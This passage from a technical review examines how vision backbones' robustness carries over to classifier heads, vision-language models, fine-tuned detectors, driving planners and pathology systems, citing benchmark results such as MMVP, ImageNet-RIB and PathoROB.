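Every image that met the margin condition kept its label under attack, as the theorem requires. Many images that did not meet it also kept their labels, so the condition greatly understates robustness. The bound on the loss is looser still. For the CIFAR-100 backbone on CIFAR-10, it allows the loss to rise by 2 × 4.4 × 0.98 = 8.6, but the loss rose by only 0.74. Across the six cases, the bound was between about 12 and 55 times the actual rise.

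The sensitivity score is more useful as a warning. The ImageNet backbone scored 1.27 on ImageNet and 53.2 on Fashion-MNIST, whose pictures are 28 pixels wide and had to be enlarged to 256. The head classified 87% of the ordinary clothing pictures correctly, so accuracy alone would not have shown that an attack could make it fail on all of them.

Nern and colleagues also recommend penalising large weights when training the head. In the CIFAR-10 case, this cut the length of the longest weight vector from 4.4 to 2.1 and the rise in loss from 0.74 to 0.46. Some of that improvement may be superficial, because halving all of a head's weights and constants shrinks its scores, which usually reduces the rise in loss without changing any predicted label.

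### Different images with nearly equal embeddings

An embedding can also fail by changing too little when the image changes in a way that matters to the application. Suppose two photographs show the same dog, facing left in one and right in the other, and their embeddings have a cosine similarity of 0.95. On a sphere of radius 1, they are √(2 − 2 × 0.95) = 0.32 apart. A linear head that has to distinguish them does best with a boundary halfway between them, which gives each a margin of 0.16. JPEG compression can change a CLIP score by 0.168 when the radius is average, so even the best linear head would have no guarantee against such compression. Larger weights would not help, because they would magnify the effect of the compression as much as the difference between the photographs.

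In *Eyes Wide Shut?*, Tong, Liu and colleagues (2024) searched for such pairs by computing CLIP and DINOv2 embeddings for photographs from ImageNet and from LAION-Aesthetics, a collection of images from the internet. They kept pairs whose cosine similarity was above 0.95 in CLIP and below 0.6 in DINOv2, and called them CLIP-blind pairs. They used the low similarity in DINOv2 as evidence that the images differed. This method misses pairs that both networks confuse, so it cannot measure how common the problem is.

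They built a benchmark called MMVP from 150 of these pairs, with 300 questions. For each pair, they found a visible difference and wrote a simple two-option question about it, such as which way a dog is facing. A model gets credit for a pair only if it answers correctly for both images, so guessing scores 25%.

The models tested were vision-language models, which give written answers to questions about images. In a typical design, such as the open model LLaVA, an image encoder (the backbone) turns the picture into vectors, and a small connector translates these for a language model, which processes them along with the question. GPT-4V, then OpenAI's leading model of this kind, got 38.7% of pairs right. Only GPT-4V and Google's Gemini did better than guessing. Four human volunteers answered 95.7% of the individual questions correctly, which means they got at least 91% of the pairs right.

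Tong and colleagues collected the model scores between September and December 2023, so the scores don't measure the performance of current systems. Their proposed explanation, that weaknesses in CLIP pass into the language models built on it, is still of interest.

Part of their evidence is the correlation between CLIP's scores and each model's across the nine visual patterns into which they sorted the questions, including orientation, counting and viewpoint. The correlation was 0.87 for LLaVA-1.5 and 0.71 for InstructBLIP, which both use CLIP, but it was also 0.79 for Google's Bard and 0.72 for Gemini, whose encoders Google had not disclosed. For GPT-4V it was 0.31. With only nine patterns, a correlation of 0.71 is compatible with a true value anywhere from roughly 0.1 to 0.9. Some patterns may also simply be hard for every model. Larger CLIP-type models did not remove the difficulty. The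 best of ten that Tong and colleagues tested on a related set matched 39.3% of pairs, and size and extra data clearly helped with only two of the nine patterns.

The experiments with a second encoder are better evidence because they changed the features and measured the effect. Replacing three-quarters of the CLIP signal in LLaVA with DINOv2's raised its MMVP score from 5.5% to 18.7%, but lowered its score on an instruction-following test from 81.8 to 75.8. Interleaving the two encoders' vectors raised the MMVP score to 16.7% without that loss. Using a higher resolution instead more than doubled the number of image vectors but raised the MMVP score by only half a point, so the gain from interleaving did not come from having more vectors.

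Interleaving helps with more than DINOv2. DINOv2 might be expected to help, since the pairs were chosen because it distinguishes them. But in the newer LLaVA-1.5, interleaving raised the score from 24.7% to 28.0% with DINOv2 and to 27.3% with MAE, an encoder not used to choose the pairs.

### Is the information missing or unused?

CLIP's image encoder produces one summary vector for the whole image and one vector for each patch. CLIP compares only the summary vector with text, and Tong and colleagues measured similarity on that vector. The two images in a CLIP-blind pair therefore have similar summary vectors, but their patch vectors, which LLaVA's language model receives, may still differ.

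Li, Koh and Du (2024), in *Exploring How Generative MLLMs Perceive More Than CLIP*, used this difference to test the explanation by comparing CLIP with language models that use the same frozen encoder. In pairs of photographs that differ only in which of two objects is on the left, CLIP matched both photographs to the correct captions in 1.9% of pairs, and LLaVA-1.5 did so in 93.2%. CLIP's accuracy on individual photographs was 49.0%, so it must have chosen the same caption for both photographs in about 94% of pairs. On a version of MMVP that they converted to caption matching, CLIP scored 14.0%, LLaVA-1.5 scored 36.0%, and LLaMA-3-V, which has a newer language model, scored 50.0%.

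Much of what CLIP appeared to lack was therefore in the encoder's output. To find where, Li and colleagues retrained LLaVA-1.5 with only the summary vector as its visual input. Its score on the left-or-right pairs fell from 68.9% to 8.7%. They also turned LLaVA-1.5 into a model that produces a single embedding, which scored 95.1% when the question accompanied the image and 0.0% when it did not. Apparently no single summary served every purpose, but one made for a particular question could keep the detail needed to answer it.

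This is only partly reassuring for an application like the town's, which attaches a linear head to one summary vector. The head cannot use detail that exists only in the patch vectors unless its developers give it those vectors, which they could do without retraining the backbone.

Later studies compare a vision-language model's answers with those of probes, small classifiers trained on the model's own visual features. In *Response Wide Shut?*, Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025) placed probes on the outputs of the encoder, the connector and the language model to find the stage at which information disappears. If a probe succeeds on a task where the full model fails, the encoder did not cause the failure.

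In *Hidden in plain sight*, Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025) conclude that the main bottleneck in vision-language models is the language model's ability to interpret visual features. On six visual tasks, such as finding the point in one picture that corresponds to a marked point in another, the full models often scored no better than chance, although their encoders had suitable features. Fu and colleagues then probed every layer and found about the same accuracy as in the encoder, so the information was still present throughout the model. The models' answers resembled those they gave without the picture.

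*Sophon* (2026), a test of spatial reasoning, found a large gap of this kind in the model Qwen2.5-VL. Probes on its frozen encoder recovered 85% to 97% of the spatial content, but the full model answered only about 50% of the questions correctly. Training on 10,000 examples raised the full model's accuracy by around 35 points but raised probe accuracy at the encoder's last layer by only 5.8 points, so most of the improvement must have come from better use of features already in the encoder.

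One proposed cause is that language models work best with things that have names. According to *VLMs Need Words* (2026), vision-language models do much better on things people can name than on unfamiliar shapes, even when the features contain enough information about both. Similarly, *Seeing but Not Believing* reports that the deeper layers often focus on the right part of the picture even when the model answers incorrectly.

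These comparisons give the probe an advantage, because researchers train it on labelled examples of the task, whereas the full model usually answers without any. A gap may therefore reflect the full model's unfamiliarity with the task as well as poor use of features. On another benchmark, BLINK, however, *Sophon* found that the full model beat the probe, because knowledge about objects and scenes helped with the questions.

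The encoder can still be the weak point. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) found that probes on frozen features recovered counts and local structure well but rarely recovered a complete three-dimensional answer. The probes used features averaged over patches, and the averaging may have removed some of the missing information.

Experiments with robot control provide stronger evidence. *VLM4VLA* (2026) adapted vision-language models to control robot arms, and compared versions with trainable and frozen encoders. Freezing the encoder of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL lowered its score on one simulated benchmark from 48.0 to 23.95. Having fewer weights to train can't fully explain the drop, because a 7-billion-parameter version with a frozen encoder had far more trainable weights than the fully trained smaller model and scored only 25.5. The paper suggests that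 the encoder's original training did not suit the scenes a robot works in, which would make this a case of distribution shift that the language model could not correct for.

The draft *VLM Robustness* directly compares more than 60 vision-language models with more than 60 encoders on ImageNet and its shifted versions. A vision-language model's robustness depended mainly on its encoder, and changing the language model made little difference. For example, models built on SigLIP were more robust than models built on CLIP. But the vision-language models were on average more robust than the encoders alone. The draft attributes this to training on questions about images, which leads a model to select the evidence relevant to a question from the encoder's fixed features. The draft is unpublished, so it should carry less weight than the published studies.

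Together, the studies support a weaker claim than Tong and colleagues made. An encoder's weaknesses limit the models built on it, especially on unfamiliar kinds of image, but many failures on clear photographs arise later, when the language model does not use the information the encoder supplies. A developer also cannot pick an encoder by its probe score alone, because in *Do VLMs Need Vision Transformers?* (2026), some encoders with higher probe accuracy produced worse vision-language models, particularly at locating objects.

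### When the source outweighs the task

A backbone can cause errors in a head even if it separates different objects well and is barely affected by blur or compression. Its embeddings also encode details irrelevant to the task, such as the lighting or the camera. If these details vary with the source of the photographs, and the sources differ in what they contain, a head can learn to base its predictions partly on the source.

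Suppose half of the town developers' training photographs show glass and half show other rubbish. Some were taken under strip lights at the recycling depot, and the rest in residents' kitchens. Because depot staff mostly photographed bottles, 90% of the glass photographs come from the depot and 90% of the others come from kitchens. The embedding reveals the lighting without error. It also contains a weaker feature, t, which is normally distributed with a mean of +1 for glass and −1 for other rubbish, and a standard deviation of 1 for each.

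On these training data, the best estimate of the log-odds that a photograph shows glass is

2t + ln 9 at the depot, and 2t − ln 9 in a kitchen,

where ln 9 is about 2.2. A linear head can compute this, and training will push it in that direction. For a typical bottle in a kitchen, with t = 1, the log-odds are 2 − 2.2 = −0.2, and the app answers "not glass". The lighting has outweighed the bottle.

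The head that uses lighting gets 93% of the training mixture right, compared with 84% for a head that uses only t. If the developers test on more photographs from the same two places, they will prefer the head that uses lighting. But residents use the app in their kitchens. If half the items there are glass, that head's accuracy falls to 72% and it recognises only 46% of the glass, while the head that uses only t would still be right 84% of the time.

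None of these photographs is damaged, so a corruption test would not reveal the problem. To find it, the developers would have to test on combinations of class and source that were rare in training, such as bottles in kitchens. In pathology, the source is the hospital or the scanner.

The backbone contributes to this error by making the source easy to identify, but the head's training data contribute just as much. If the developers had photographed glass and other rubbish equally often in both places, the lighting would have carried no information about the class, so the head would not have learned to use it. A backbone that discarded the lighting would also have prevented the error, even with the unbalanced training data.

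### What can stop an error

A wide margin prevents errors caused by movement of the embedding. An application can compute the margin for every photograph it receives, without knowing the right answer, and ask for another picture when the margin is small. This check does little against a misleading source. A kitchen photograph with t = 0 is equally typical of glass and of other rubbish, but the head in the example gives it a 90% probability of not being glass, which the app would treat as a safe answer.

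Another sensor can catch errors of all three kinds, provided its own errors have different causes. A barcode reader does not depend on lighting the way the embedding does, and a scale can distinguish a full bottle from an empty one when the camera cannot. A second backbone offers weaker protection because it works from the same photograph, and its value depends on how it differs from the first. *Text Is Just Another Shot in Vision-Language Models* (2026) trained classifiers on the combined features of two frozen encoders. Adding DINOv3 to CLIP gave higher accuracy than adding SigLIP, which, like CLIP, had learned from images paired with text. The study did not measure how often one encoder corrected the other's mistakes.

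Later stages of a system can sometimes make up for poor features. Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, disrupted the exchange of information between image vectors in three models built on CLIP. They found that the language model could largely recover the lost performance because the vectors it received still contained useful information.

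A separate check after the prediction works best if it uses the object itself or the original photograph. For example, a depot worker who picks the bottle out of the paper does not rely on the embedding. A second head that checks the first head's answers from the same embedding may catch a badly placed boundary, but it will struggle with a CLIP-blind pair just as the first did.

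## Does a backbone's robustness survive transfer to another task?

Most robustness scores for backbones come from ImageNet, where the task is to name the main object in a photograph. Few applications do exactly that. The town's app sorts rubbish, and other systems draw boxes around pedestrians or steer cars. A developer who picks a backbone for its ImageNet-C score assumes that the backbone's robustness will carry over to the new task and that training for that task won't destroy it.

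### From ImageNet to detection and segmentation

Yamada and Otani (2022), in *Does Robustness on ImageNet Transfer to Downstream Tasks?*, tested this assumption on four backbones trained on ImageNet. The first was an ordinary ResNet-50. The next two were ResNet-50s that other researchers had hardened against corruption by training them on altered images, one with a method called ANT and the other with a combination of methods called DeepAug+. The fourth was Swin-T, a small Swin that had not been hardened. It has 28 million parameters, compared with the ResNet's 25 million.

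They froze each backbone and trained two heads on it, one to detect objects in COCO and one to label every pixel in ADE20K, a scene dataset with 150 classes. Then they applied the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions to the test images. The table gives the percentage of the clean score that each system lost. The last column weights each group by its number of corruptions, which is three for noise and four for each of the others.

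| Task | Backbone | Noise | Blur | Digital | Weather | All 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Ordinary ResNet-50 | 36.09 | 44.00 | 21.17 | 17.59 | 29.3 |
| Detection | ANT | 21.90 | 39.25 | 17.70 | 16.22 | 23.9 |
| Detection | DeepAug+ | 16.39 | 29.25 | 15.49 | 11.27 | 18.2 |
| Detection | Swin-T | 18.01 | 38.18 | 17.90 | 10.12 | 21.3 |
| Segmentation | Ordinary ResNet-50 | 48.98 | 29.42 | 17.01 | 25.68 | 29.0 |
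| Segmentation | ANT | 17.78 | 23.41 | 12.99 | 25.62 | 20.1 |
| Segmentation | DeepAug+ | 20.07 | 19.47 | 13.01 | 19.12 | 17.8 |
| Segmentation | Swin-T | 13.57 | 23.50 | 16.42 | 14.28 | 17.2 |

Much of the robustness gained from hardening carried over to the new tasks when the backbone was frozen. DeepAug+ lost less than the ordinary ResNet in every column. Swin-T, which had not been hardened, did nearly as well as DeepAug+ on detection and slightly better on segmentation.

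Developers of detectors usually fine-tune the whole network, however. When Yamada and Otani did this, the hardened ResNets still lost less performance than the ordinary one on detection and segmentation. Swin-T lost the least, even though DeepAug+ was the most robust of the four on ImageNet-C. On CIFAR-10, the ordinary ResNet was the most robust, which is odd because classifying small photographs is closer to the original ImageNet task than object detection is. Yamada and Otani suspect that the hardening methods partly overfit ImageNet's benchmarks.

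### Weights or architecture?

They explain the results by whether the robustness comes from the weights or the architecture. Hardening a ResNet changes its weights, and fine-tuning can undo the hardening by changing them again. Fine-tuning doesn't change Swin-T's architecture, so the model keeps any robustness that comes from it.

An experiment with learning rates partly supports this. Yamada and Otani fine-tuned a detector with a hardened ResNet backbone at progressively lower learning rates, and corruption reduced its score by a smaller percentage. But the lower rates also reduced the detector's scores on both clean and corrupted images, so a developer would gain nothing by using them.

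The case for architecture is weaker because Swin-T also had different pretrained weights from the ResNets, and Yamada and Otani fine-tuned it with different settings. Their experiments with larger Swins show that weights matter too. When both were pretrained on the standard ImageNet collection, Swin-Base usually lost more performance on corrupted images than the smaller Swin-Small. But a Swin-Base pretrained on the much larger ImageNet-22k lost less than Swin-Small on segmentation. The two Base models have the same design and number of parameters, so the difference between them must come from their pretrained weights, and it survived full fine-tuning.

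### Hardening against attacks

Robustness to adversarial attacks transfers even less predictably. Yamada and Otani fine-tuned four ResNet-50s that other researchers had trained to resist attacks, each at a different strength. The one trained on the weakest attacks had the best ImageNet-C score, but after fine-tuning it lost the largest share of its score on both detection and segmentation. However, it was also the most accurate of the four on clean images.

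*Benchmarking Robust Self-Supervised Learning Across Diverse Downstream Tasks* (Kowalczuk, Dubiński and colleagues, 2024) studied backbones trained without labels, attacking both their embeddings and the final outputs for classification, segmentation and depth estimation. The best available adversarial fine-tuning methods for hardening these backbones had been tested only on classification. On other tasks, they significantly reduced performance both with and without an attack. If one team hardens a shared backbone for its own classifier, the backbone could therefore become worse for another team's depth estimator. These results concern deliberate attacks, so they don't show that hardening against blur or noise has the same side effect.

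### Why fine-tuning can erase robustness

Suppose the town's developers attach a new head with random weights to DINOv2 and fine-tune the whole network at once. For a photograph of a glass bottle, the head converts its four scores into probabilities p_k, and the usual loss is −ln p_glass. The gradient of this loss with respect to the embedding z is

g = Σ_k (p_k − y_k) w_k,

where y_k is 1 for glass and 0 for the other bins. Training changes the backbone so that z moves in the direction −g. At the start, each probability is about 1/4, so

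g = −¾ w_glass + ¼ (w_paper + w_plastics + w_other).

The four weight vectors are random at this point, so the first updates push the bottle's embedding in a direction unrelated to glass. If the developers had first trained the head until it gave glass a probability of 97% and each other bin 1%, the coefficients would be −0.03 and 0.01, which is 25 times smaller, and w_glass would already point towards features that distinguish glass. g itself would probably shrink by less than 25-fold, because trained weight vectors tend to be longer than random ones. Developers can also start the head with all its weights at zero, which makes g zero, so the backbone does not move until the head has begun to learn.

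Moving the embeddings would do little harm if they all moved together, since the head could follow them. But they don't. Take a simplified backbone that is a single matrix, f(x) = Bx. One training step on photograph x with learning rate η changes B by −η g xᵀ, so the embedding of some other photograph x′ changes by

−η g (x · x′).

Fine-tuning moves a photograph's embedding a long way if the photograph resembles the training photographs, because x · x′ is large, and not at all if x · x′ = 0. If the developers fine-tune only on daytime photographs, the head adapts to the new positions of the daytime embeddings. The embeddings of unusual night photographs stay nearer their old positions, where the head no longer fits them. Researchers call this feature distortion. Accuracy on daytime photographs can rise throughout, so an ordinary test would not reveal the distortion.

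### Probing first, or averaging the weights

One remedy is to train the head before the backbone. Hwang, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness After Fine-Tuning*, credit this method, LP-FT, to Kumar and colleagues. If θ₀ stands for the backbone's original weights and W and b for the head's, the two steps are:

1. Choose W and b to minimise Σ_i L(W f(x_i; θ₀) + b, y_i), keeping θ₀ fixed.
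2. Starting from that head and from θ₀, minimise the same sum over W, b and the backbone's weights θ together.

The first step is ordinary linear probing. It makes the early updates in the second step smaller and better directed, but the backbone can still drift far from θ₀ if training continues long enough.

WiSE-FT, which Hwang and colleagues credit to Wortsman and colleagues, works after fine-tuning has finished. It averages the original weights θ₀ with the fine-tuned weights θ₁:

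θ_α = (1 − α) θ₀ + α θ₁.

The result is the original network at α = 0 and the fine-tuned one at α = 1. At α = 0.5, every weight is halfway between its original and fine-tuned values. The application runs one network of the usual size, so the method adds no computation at prediction time, but the developer has to choose α.

Averaging a fine-tuned network's weights with the original's can restore more of the original representation than averaging the two networks' embeddings. Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, measured this with centred kernel alignment, which is 1 when two networks arrange the same images identically apart from rotation and overall scale. Fine-tuning CLIP on ImageNet reduced its similarity to the original to 0.40. Averaging the original and fine-tuned embeddings gave 0.67, and averaging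 the weights gave 0.83.

WiSE-FT needs a head for both the original and the fine-tuned network. CLIP has one for the original because the embeddings of its phrases serve as head weights. The town's developers, who use DINOv2, would have to train one by linear probing. They could then combine the two methods by fine-tuning from that head and averaging the resulting weights with those of the probed model.

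### ImageNet-RIB

Most earlier tests of these methods fine-tuned a network on ImageNet alone. Hwang and colleagues built ImageNet-RIB, short for Robustness Inheritance Benchmark, to see what happens with other fine-tuning data. It uses eight datasets with ImageNet's categories: V2, A, R, Sketch, ObjectNet, ImageNet-C, and cartoon and drawing versions of ImageNet photographs. They fine-tune a network on one set, test it on the other seven, and repeat this until each set has served once for fine-tuning. If A_pre^(j) is the original network's accuracy on set j and A_i^(j) is its accuracy there after fine-tuning on set i, the robustness improvement is

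RI_i = (1/7) Σ_{j≠i} (A_i^(j) − A_pre^(j)),

and mRI is the average of the eight values. Unlike effective robustness, it compares a network only with its own earlier self.

The table covers four versions of the vision transformer ViT-B/16, each pretrained on different data. The first row gives the average accuracy on the eight sets before fine-tuning, and each later row gives that accuracy plus a method's mRI. "Weight soup" is the plain average of four networks: the original, an ordinary fine-tuned copy, and two copies fine-tuned with penalties against forgetting.

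| | ImageNet | ImageNet-21k | OpenAI's CLIP data | LAION-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 41.8 | 56.6 | 60.6 | 60.4 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 43.1 | 51.1 | 22.6 | 22.3 |
| Linear probing | 42.5 | 56.3 | 58.6 | 58.4 |
| LP-FT | 44.1 | 54.0 | 23.7 | 23.3 |
| WiSE-FT | 45.4 | 58.3 | 42.5 | 38.8 |
| Weight soup | 45.7 | 58.8 | 44.6 | 42.5 |

The backbones pretrained on the most data went from being the most robust before fine-tuning to the least robust after it. A network pretrained on LAION-2B's two billion images ended about 21 points below one pretrained only on ImageNet. WiSE-FT recovered some of the loss, but only linear probing prevented most of it. A frozen CLIP and an averaged ImageNet-21k network had similar scores, at 58.6 and 58.8. However, probing usually gives lower accuracy on the fine-tuning set itself, which mRI excludes.

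LP-FT, which trains the head before fine-tuning the whole network, hardly helped the two networks with the most pretraining data. Hwang and colleagues had already trained every network on ImageNet and kept its classifier, so a random head can't have caused the collapse of these two. Something else destroyed their features, though feature distortion by a random head may still matter in other cases.

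Hwang and colleagues looked for the cause of the lost robustness. Overfitting seems unlikely, since OpenAI's network learned the new data most slowly and lost its robustness early in training. A much smaller learning rate did not prevent the loss. The unusual style of sketches and cartoons doesn't explain it either, because fine-tuning on ImageNet's ordinary validation photographs had a similar effect. CLIP's training method alone doesn't explain it, because the loss in a smaller CLIP model grew with the amount of pretraining data. Its mRI was −7.3 points after pretraining on 100 million LAION images, −23.8 after 400 million and −33.0 after two billion.

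The size of the fine-tuning set did matter. When Hwang and colleagues fine-tuned a LAION-2B network on subsets of ImageNet's training photographs, the smaller subsets did more damage, both on ImageNet and on the shifted sets. This fits the results of Morelli and colleagues, who report that OpenAI's ViT-B/16 averaged 59.5% on four shifted sets before fine-tuning on the whole ImageNet training set and 59.1% afterwards. Fine-tuning CLIP therefore does not always cause the collapse. But a town with a few thousand photographs of rubbish is closer to the small subsets that did more damage, and would be safer with a frozen backbone. Why more pretraining data makes the loss worse remains unexplained.

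Some of the gains in the ImageNet column may be overstated. The cartoon, drawing and ImageNet-C sets are altered copies of the same validation photographs, and ImageNet-R shares images with Sketch. A network fine-tuned on one of these sets can therefore be tested on pictures it was trained on.

### Limiting how far the embeddings move

Instead of repairing the network after fine-tuning, Morelli and colleagues add a penalty during it. If r⁰ is an image's embedding in the original CLIP and r is its embedding in the network under training, the simplest penalty is

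λ ‖r − r⁰‖²,

where λ sets its strength. They call this L2 regularisation. It treats movement in every direction as equally bad.

Their own method, SAE-FT, uses a sparse autoencoder to distinguish between directions. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites an embedding as a long list of feature activations, nearly all of them zero, and then reconstructs the embedding from the list:

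s = TopK(W_e r), r̃ = W_d s.

TopK keeps the k largest activations and sets the rest to zero. Morelli and colleagues train the autoencoder on the original CLIP and then fix it. Some of the resulting features have a recognisable meaning, such as a ladder or red paint. The penalty has two parts. With Δr and Δs for the changes in the embedding and the activations, and p for the length of the list, it is

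λ₁ ‖Δr − W_d Δs‖² + λ₂ (1/p) Σ |s_k|,

where the last sum covers only the features that were inactive for that image in the original CLIP. The first part discourages changes that the known features can't express, and the second discourages new features from appearing. The network remains free to change the strength of features it already used. In one example, the original CLIP mistook a fire truck for a pickup truck, and SAE-FT corrected it by strengthening "ladder" and weakening "red paint".

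Ordinary fine-tuning left only 19% of the original features active, compared with 43% for WiSE-FT, 67% for L2 regularisation and 78% for SAE-FT. The table compares accuracy after fine-tuning the same CLIP model on ImageNet. The last column is from separate fine-tuning on iWildCam, a set of wildlife camera photographs, and gives the F1 score out of 100 on the shifted test set.

| Method | ImageNet | Average of R, A, Sketch and V2 | iWildCam, shifted |
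|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 68.3 | 59.5 | 11.0 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 81.3 | 59.1 | 35.6 |
| WiSE-FT | 81.7 | 64.4 | 33.1 (best α) |
| L2 regularisation | 82.8 | 64.5 | 34.7 |
| SAE-FT | 82.9 | 64.6 | 38.1 |

On the ImageNet shifts, the autoencoder barely improves on the simple penalty, scoring 64.6 against 64.5, with a standard deviation of 0.1 over three runs. Morelli and colleagues call the gain marginal and argue that the main benefit is being able to see which features change. SAE-FT did better on the wildlife photographs, but its score there varied more, with a standard deviation of 1.6.

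Staying close to the original network was a mistake on the wildlife task, because CLIP could barely recognise the animals before fine-tuning. Averaging its original weights back in made the fine-tuned network worse. With α = 0.5, the score on shifted data fell to 30.8, and even with the best value, α = 0.8, it stayed below that of ordinary fine-tuning. The town's developers should check how well a linear probe does before they use WiSE-FT, because there is little worth preserving if the original features are poor for the task.

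A fine-tuned backbone may also be less useful to others who adopt it. Morelli and colleagues tested the ImageNet models on four other sets of photographs without further training, using CLIP's phrases as the head. The original CLIP averaged 86.7%, the ordinary fine-tuned version 83.1% and the SAE-FT version 87.8%.

### Copying attention instead of weights

If fine-tuning puts a backbone's robust weights at risk, a developer might try transferring its attention maps instead. In each layer of a transformer, an attention map records how much information each patch vector draws from each of the others. In attention transfer, a new network starts from random weights and learns to reproduce a pretrained network's attention maps while it learns the task. Earlier work found that networks trained this way come close to fine-tuned networks in accuracy but are less robust.

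Ponnock (2026), in *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?*, asked whether students trained to copy a teacher's attention are less robust than fine-tuned networks because they copy it badly. He trained small vision transformers on 100 ImageNet classes, with three runs for each method. The students copied the attention almost perfectly. By the usual measure of difference between distributions, their attention maps ended 97 times closer to the teacher's than those of networks fine-tuned from the teacher's weights. But the students were still less robust. Their ratio of accuracy on shifted images to accuracy on ordinary images was 5.8, 3.2 and 1.8 percentage points lower than the fine-tuned networks' in the three runs.

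Most of this gap came from stopping training too soon. Ponnock's rule ended a run when ordinary accuracy stopped improving, while robustness was still rising. When he let the students train for the full 300 passes through the data, the gaps fell to 0.4, 0.1 and 1.1 points, although the students' attention maps had hardly changed since early in training. He also forced their attention to become more varied and detected no effect on robustness, though with three runs he could have missed an effect of a few points.

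The experiment suggests that robustness depends on the features a network learns, which attention maps don't show. It also suggests that developers who stop training when ordinary accuracy levels off may give up some robustness. This second finding is tentative, because Ponnock reports that the trend with training time reverses under Taori and colleagues' definition of effective robustness, and because the one fine-tuned network he tested stayed more than four points ahead of the fully trained students on ImageNet-C.

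### Driving and robot control

Recent driving studies come closest to testing the backbone's own contribution, because they replace it while keeping the rest of the system much the same. In *The Constant Eye*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) replaced the backbone in three programs that plan a car's path from camera images. They used an image generator to repaint real street scenes in styles such as heavy snow, dusk and a toy world, while leaving the road layout almost unchanged. The planners' score combines collisions, staying on the road, progress and comfort. The table gives the percentage of its score that each planner lost on styles it had not seen in training.

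| Planner | Original backbone | Original backbone, also trained on other repainted styles | Frozen DINOv3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTF | 10.1 | 3.8 | 1.0 |
| DiffusionDrive | 7.9 | 5.3 | 0.7 |
| GTRS-Dense | 5.8 | 3.1 | 0.7 |

Switching to DINOv3 removed most of the loss without any repainted training images, and did so for planners that work in quite different ways. Wang and colleagues also added a small adapter between the backbone and the planner, so the backbone was not the only change. Generated snow may also differ from real snow in ways that affect camera images.

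To avoid the problem with the adapter, Wang and colleagues ran a second experiment in which they trained LTF with the same smaller DINOv3 and the same adapter, once with the backbone frozen and once with full fine-tuning. Both versions scored 86.4 on the original scenes. On the repainted ones, the frozen version lost 2.2%, while the fine-tuned version lost 7.5%, not much less than LTF with its original backbone. Much of the planner's protection therefore depended on keeping the robust backbone's weights frozen. On a larger set of ordinary scenes, fine-tuning gained just 0.4 points.

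Mallak and Maalouf (2026), in *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*, trained driving programs in a simulator on dry rural roads in summer daylight, then tested them after changing the season, weather, time of day, type of road or other road users. A small transformer that learned from pixels alone completed 57.2% of its drives under these shifts. The same kind of transformer completed 84.0% with frozen DINO features, 86.4% with CLIP and 88.5% with BLIP-2, another image-text model. But BLIP-2's success rate was only 60.6% on urban roads in dry summer daylight, and it would be hard to use in a car because it needed more than two seconds per image.

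Only some pretrained backbones help an agent handle distribution shift. *Toward Planning Representations That Separate Task Structure from Visual Content* (2026) compares several frozen encoders under the same learning algorithm, with agents that must cope with changes in the appearance of a house. At the first level of change, the agent with DINOv2 succeeded 72% of the time, compared with 52% for an agent that learned its own encoder from scratch. Agents with two other self-supervised encoders, I-JEPA and MAE, did worse than both, succeeding at most 47% and 35% of the time.

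Freezing can also reduce performance far more than it did in the driving experiment. In *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations* (2026), a robot policy built on DINOv2 succeeded in 97.0% of tasks after full fine-tuning, but in only 77.2% with the backbone frozen. A policy whose encoder started from random weights did about as well as the frozen one, at 78.1%. A probe showed that the frozen features kept much less of the detail needed to choose an action. A developer in this position has to fine-tune, and could try to limit the loss of robustness with WiSE-FT or a penalty on how far the backbone moves from its pretrained state. However, Hwang and colleagues and Morelli and colleagues tested those methods on image classification, not on robots.

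## What has been measured in medical applications?

The town's app failed when its head relied on the lighting at the recycling depot instead of on the bottle. In medicine, a head can similarly rely on features of the hospital where an image was made. The most thorough measurements come from pathology, in which doctors diagnose disease from thin slices of tissue. Laboratories cut, stain and scan these slices differently, so slides from two hospitals can differ visibly in colour even when the tissue is alike.

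Pathology is a clear test of a shared backbone because developers of pathology systems often leave the backbone frozen. A scanned slide can have more than a billion pixels, so they cut it into small patches, compute an embedding for each patch, and train only the part that turns embeddings into a diagnosis. *Domain-generalizable oral cancer classification* lists six backbones whose developers report strong results with frozen features and little labelled data, but notes that performance still varies from site to site. Slide archives record which hospital each slide came from, so researchers can check whether an embedding mainly reflects the disease or the hospital.

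### The robustness index

De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, made this check by looking at each patch's 50 nearest neighbours, meaning the patches with the most similar embeddings. They counted how many of these neighbours showed the same type of cancer and how many came from the same medical centre. Their robustness index is the ratio of the two totals over all patches:

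R = (neighbours of the same class) / (neighbours from the same centre).

A value above 1 means that the class shapes the neighbourhoods more than the centre does. The ratio has no upper limit.

PathoROB, a benchmark that followed in 2026, uses the same name for a different formula. It ignores neighbours that match the patch in both class and centre, and neighbours that match it in neither. Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models*, explain that the closeness of such neighbours can't be credited to the biology or to the centre in particular. Let SO be the number of neighbours with the same class from another centre, and OS the number with another class from the same centre. Then

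RI = SO / (SO + OS),

again with totals over all patches. This index runs from 0, where the centre decides everything, to 1, where the biology does.

Suppose a tumour patch comes from Hospital A, and we look at its ten nearest neighbours under two backbones.

| Neighbours | Backbone 1 | Backbone 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Tumour, Hospital A | 6 | 5 |
| Tumour, Hospital B | 1 | 3 |
| Normal tissue, Hospital A | 3 | 1 |
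| Normal tissue, Hospital B | 0 | 1 |
| Original ratio | 7/9 = 0.78 | 8/6 = 1.33 |
| Later index | 1/4 = 0.25 | 3/4 = 0.75 |

The neighbours in the first row count in both the numerator and the denominator of the original ratio, which pulls it towards 1. If Backbone 1 had 40 more tumour neighbours from Hospital A, its ratio would rise to 47/49, or 0.96, but its later index would stay at 0.25. A ratio just below 1 can therefore hide a strong hospital influence.

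### Ten backbones and their errors

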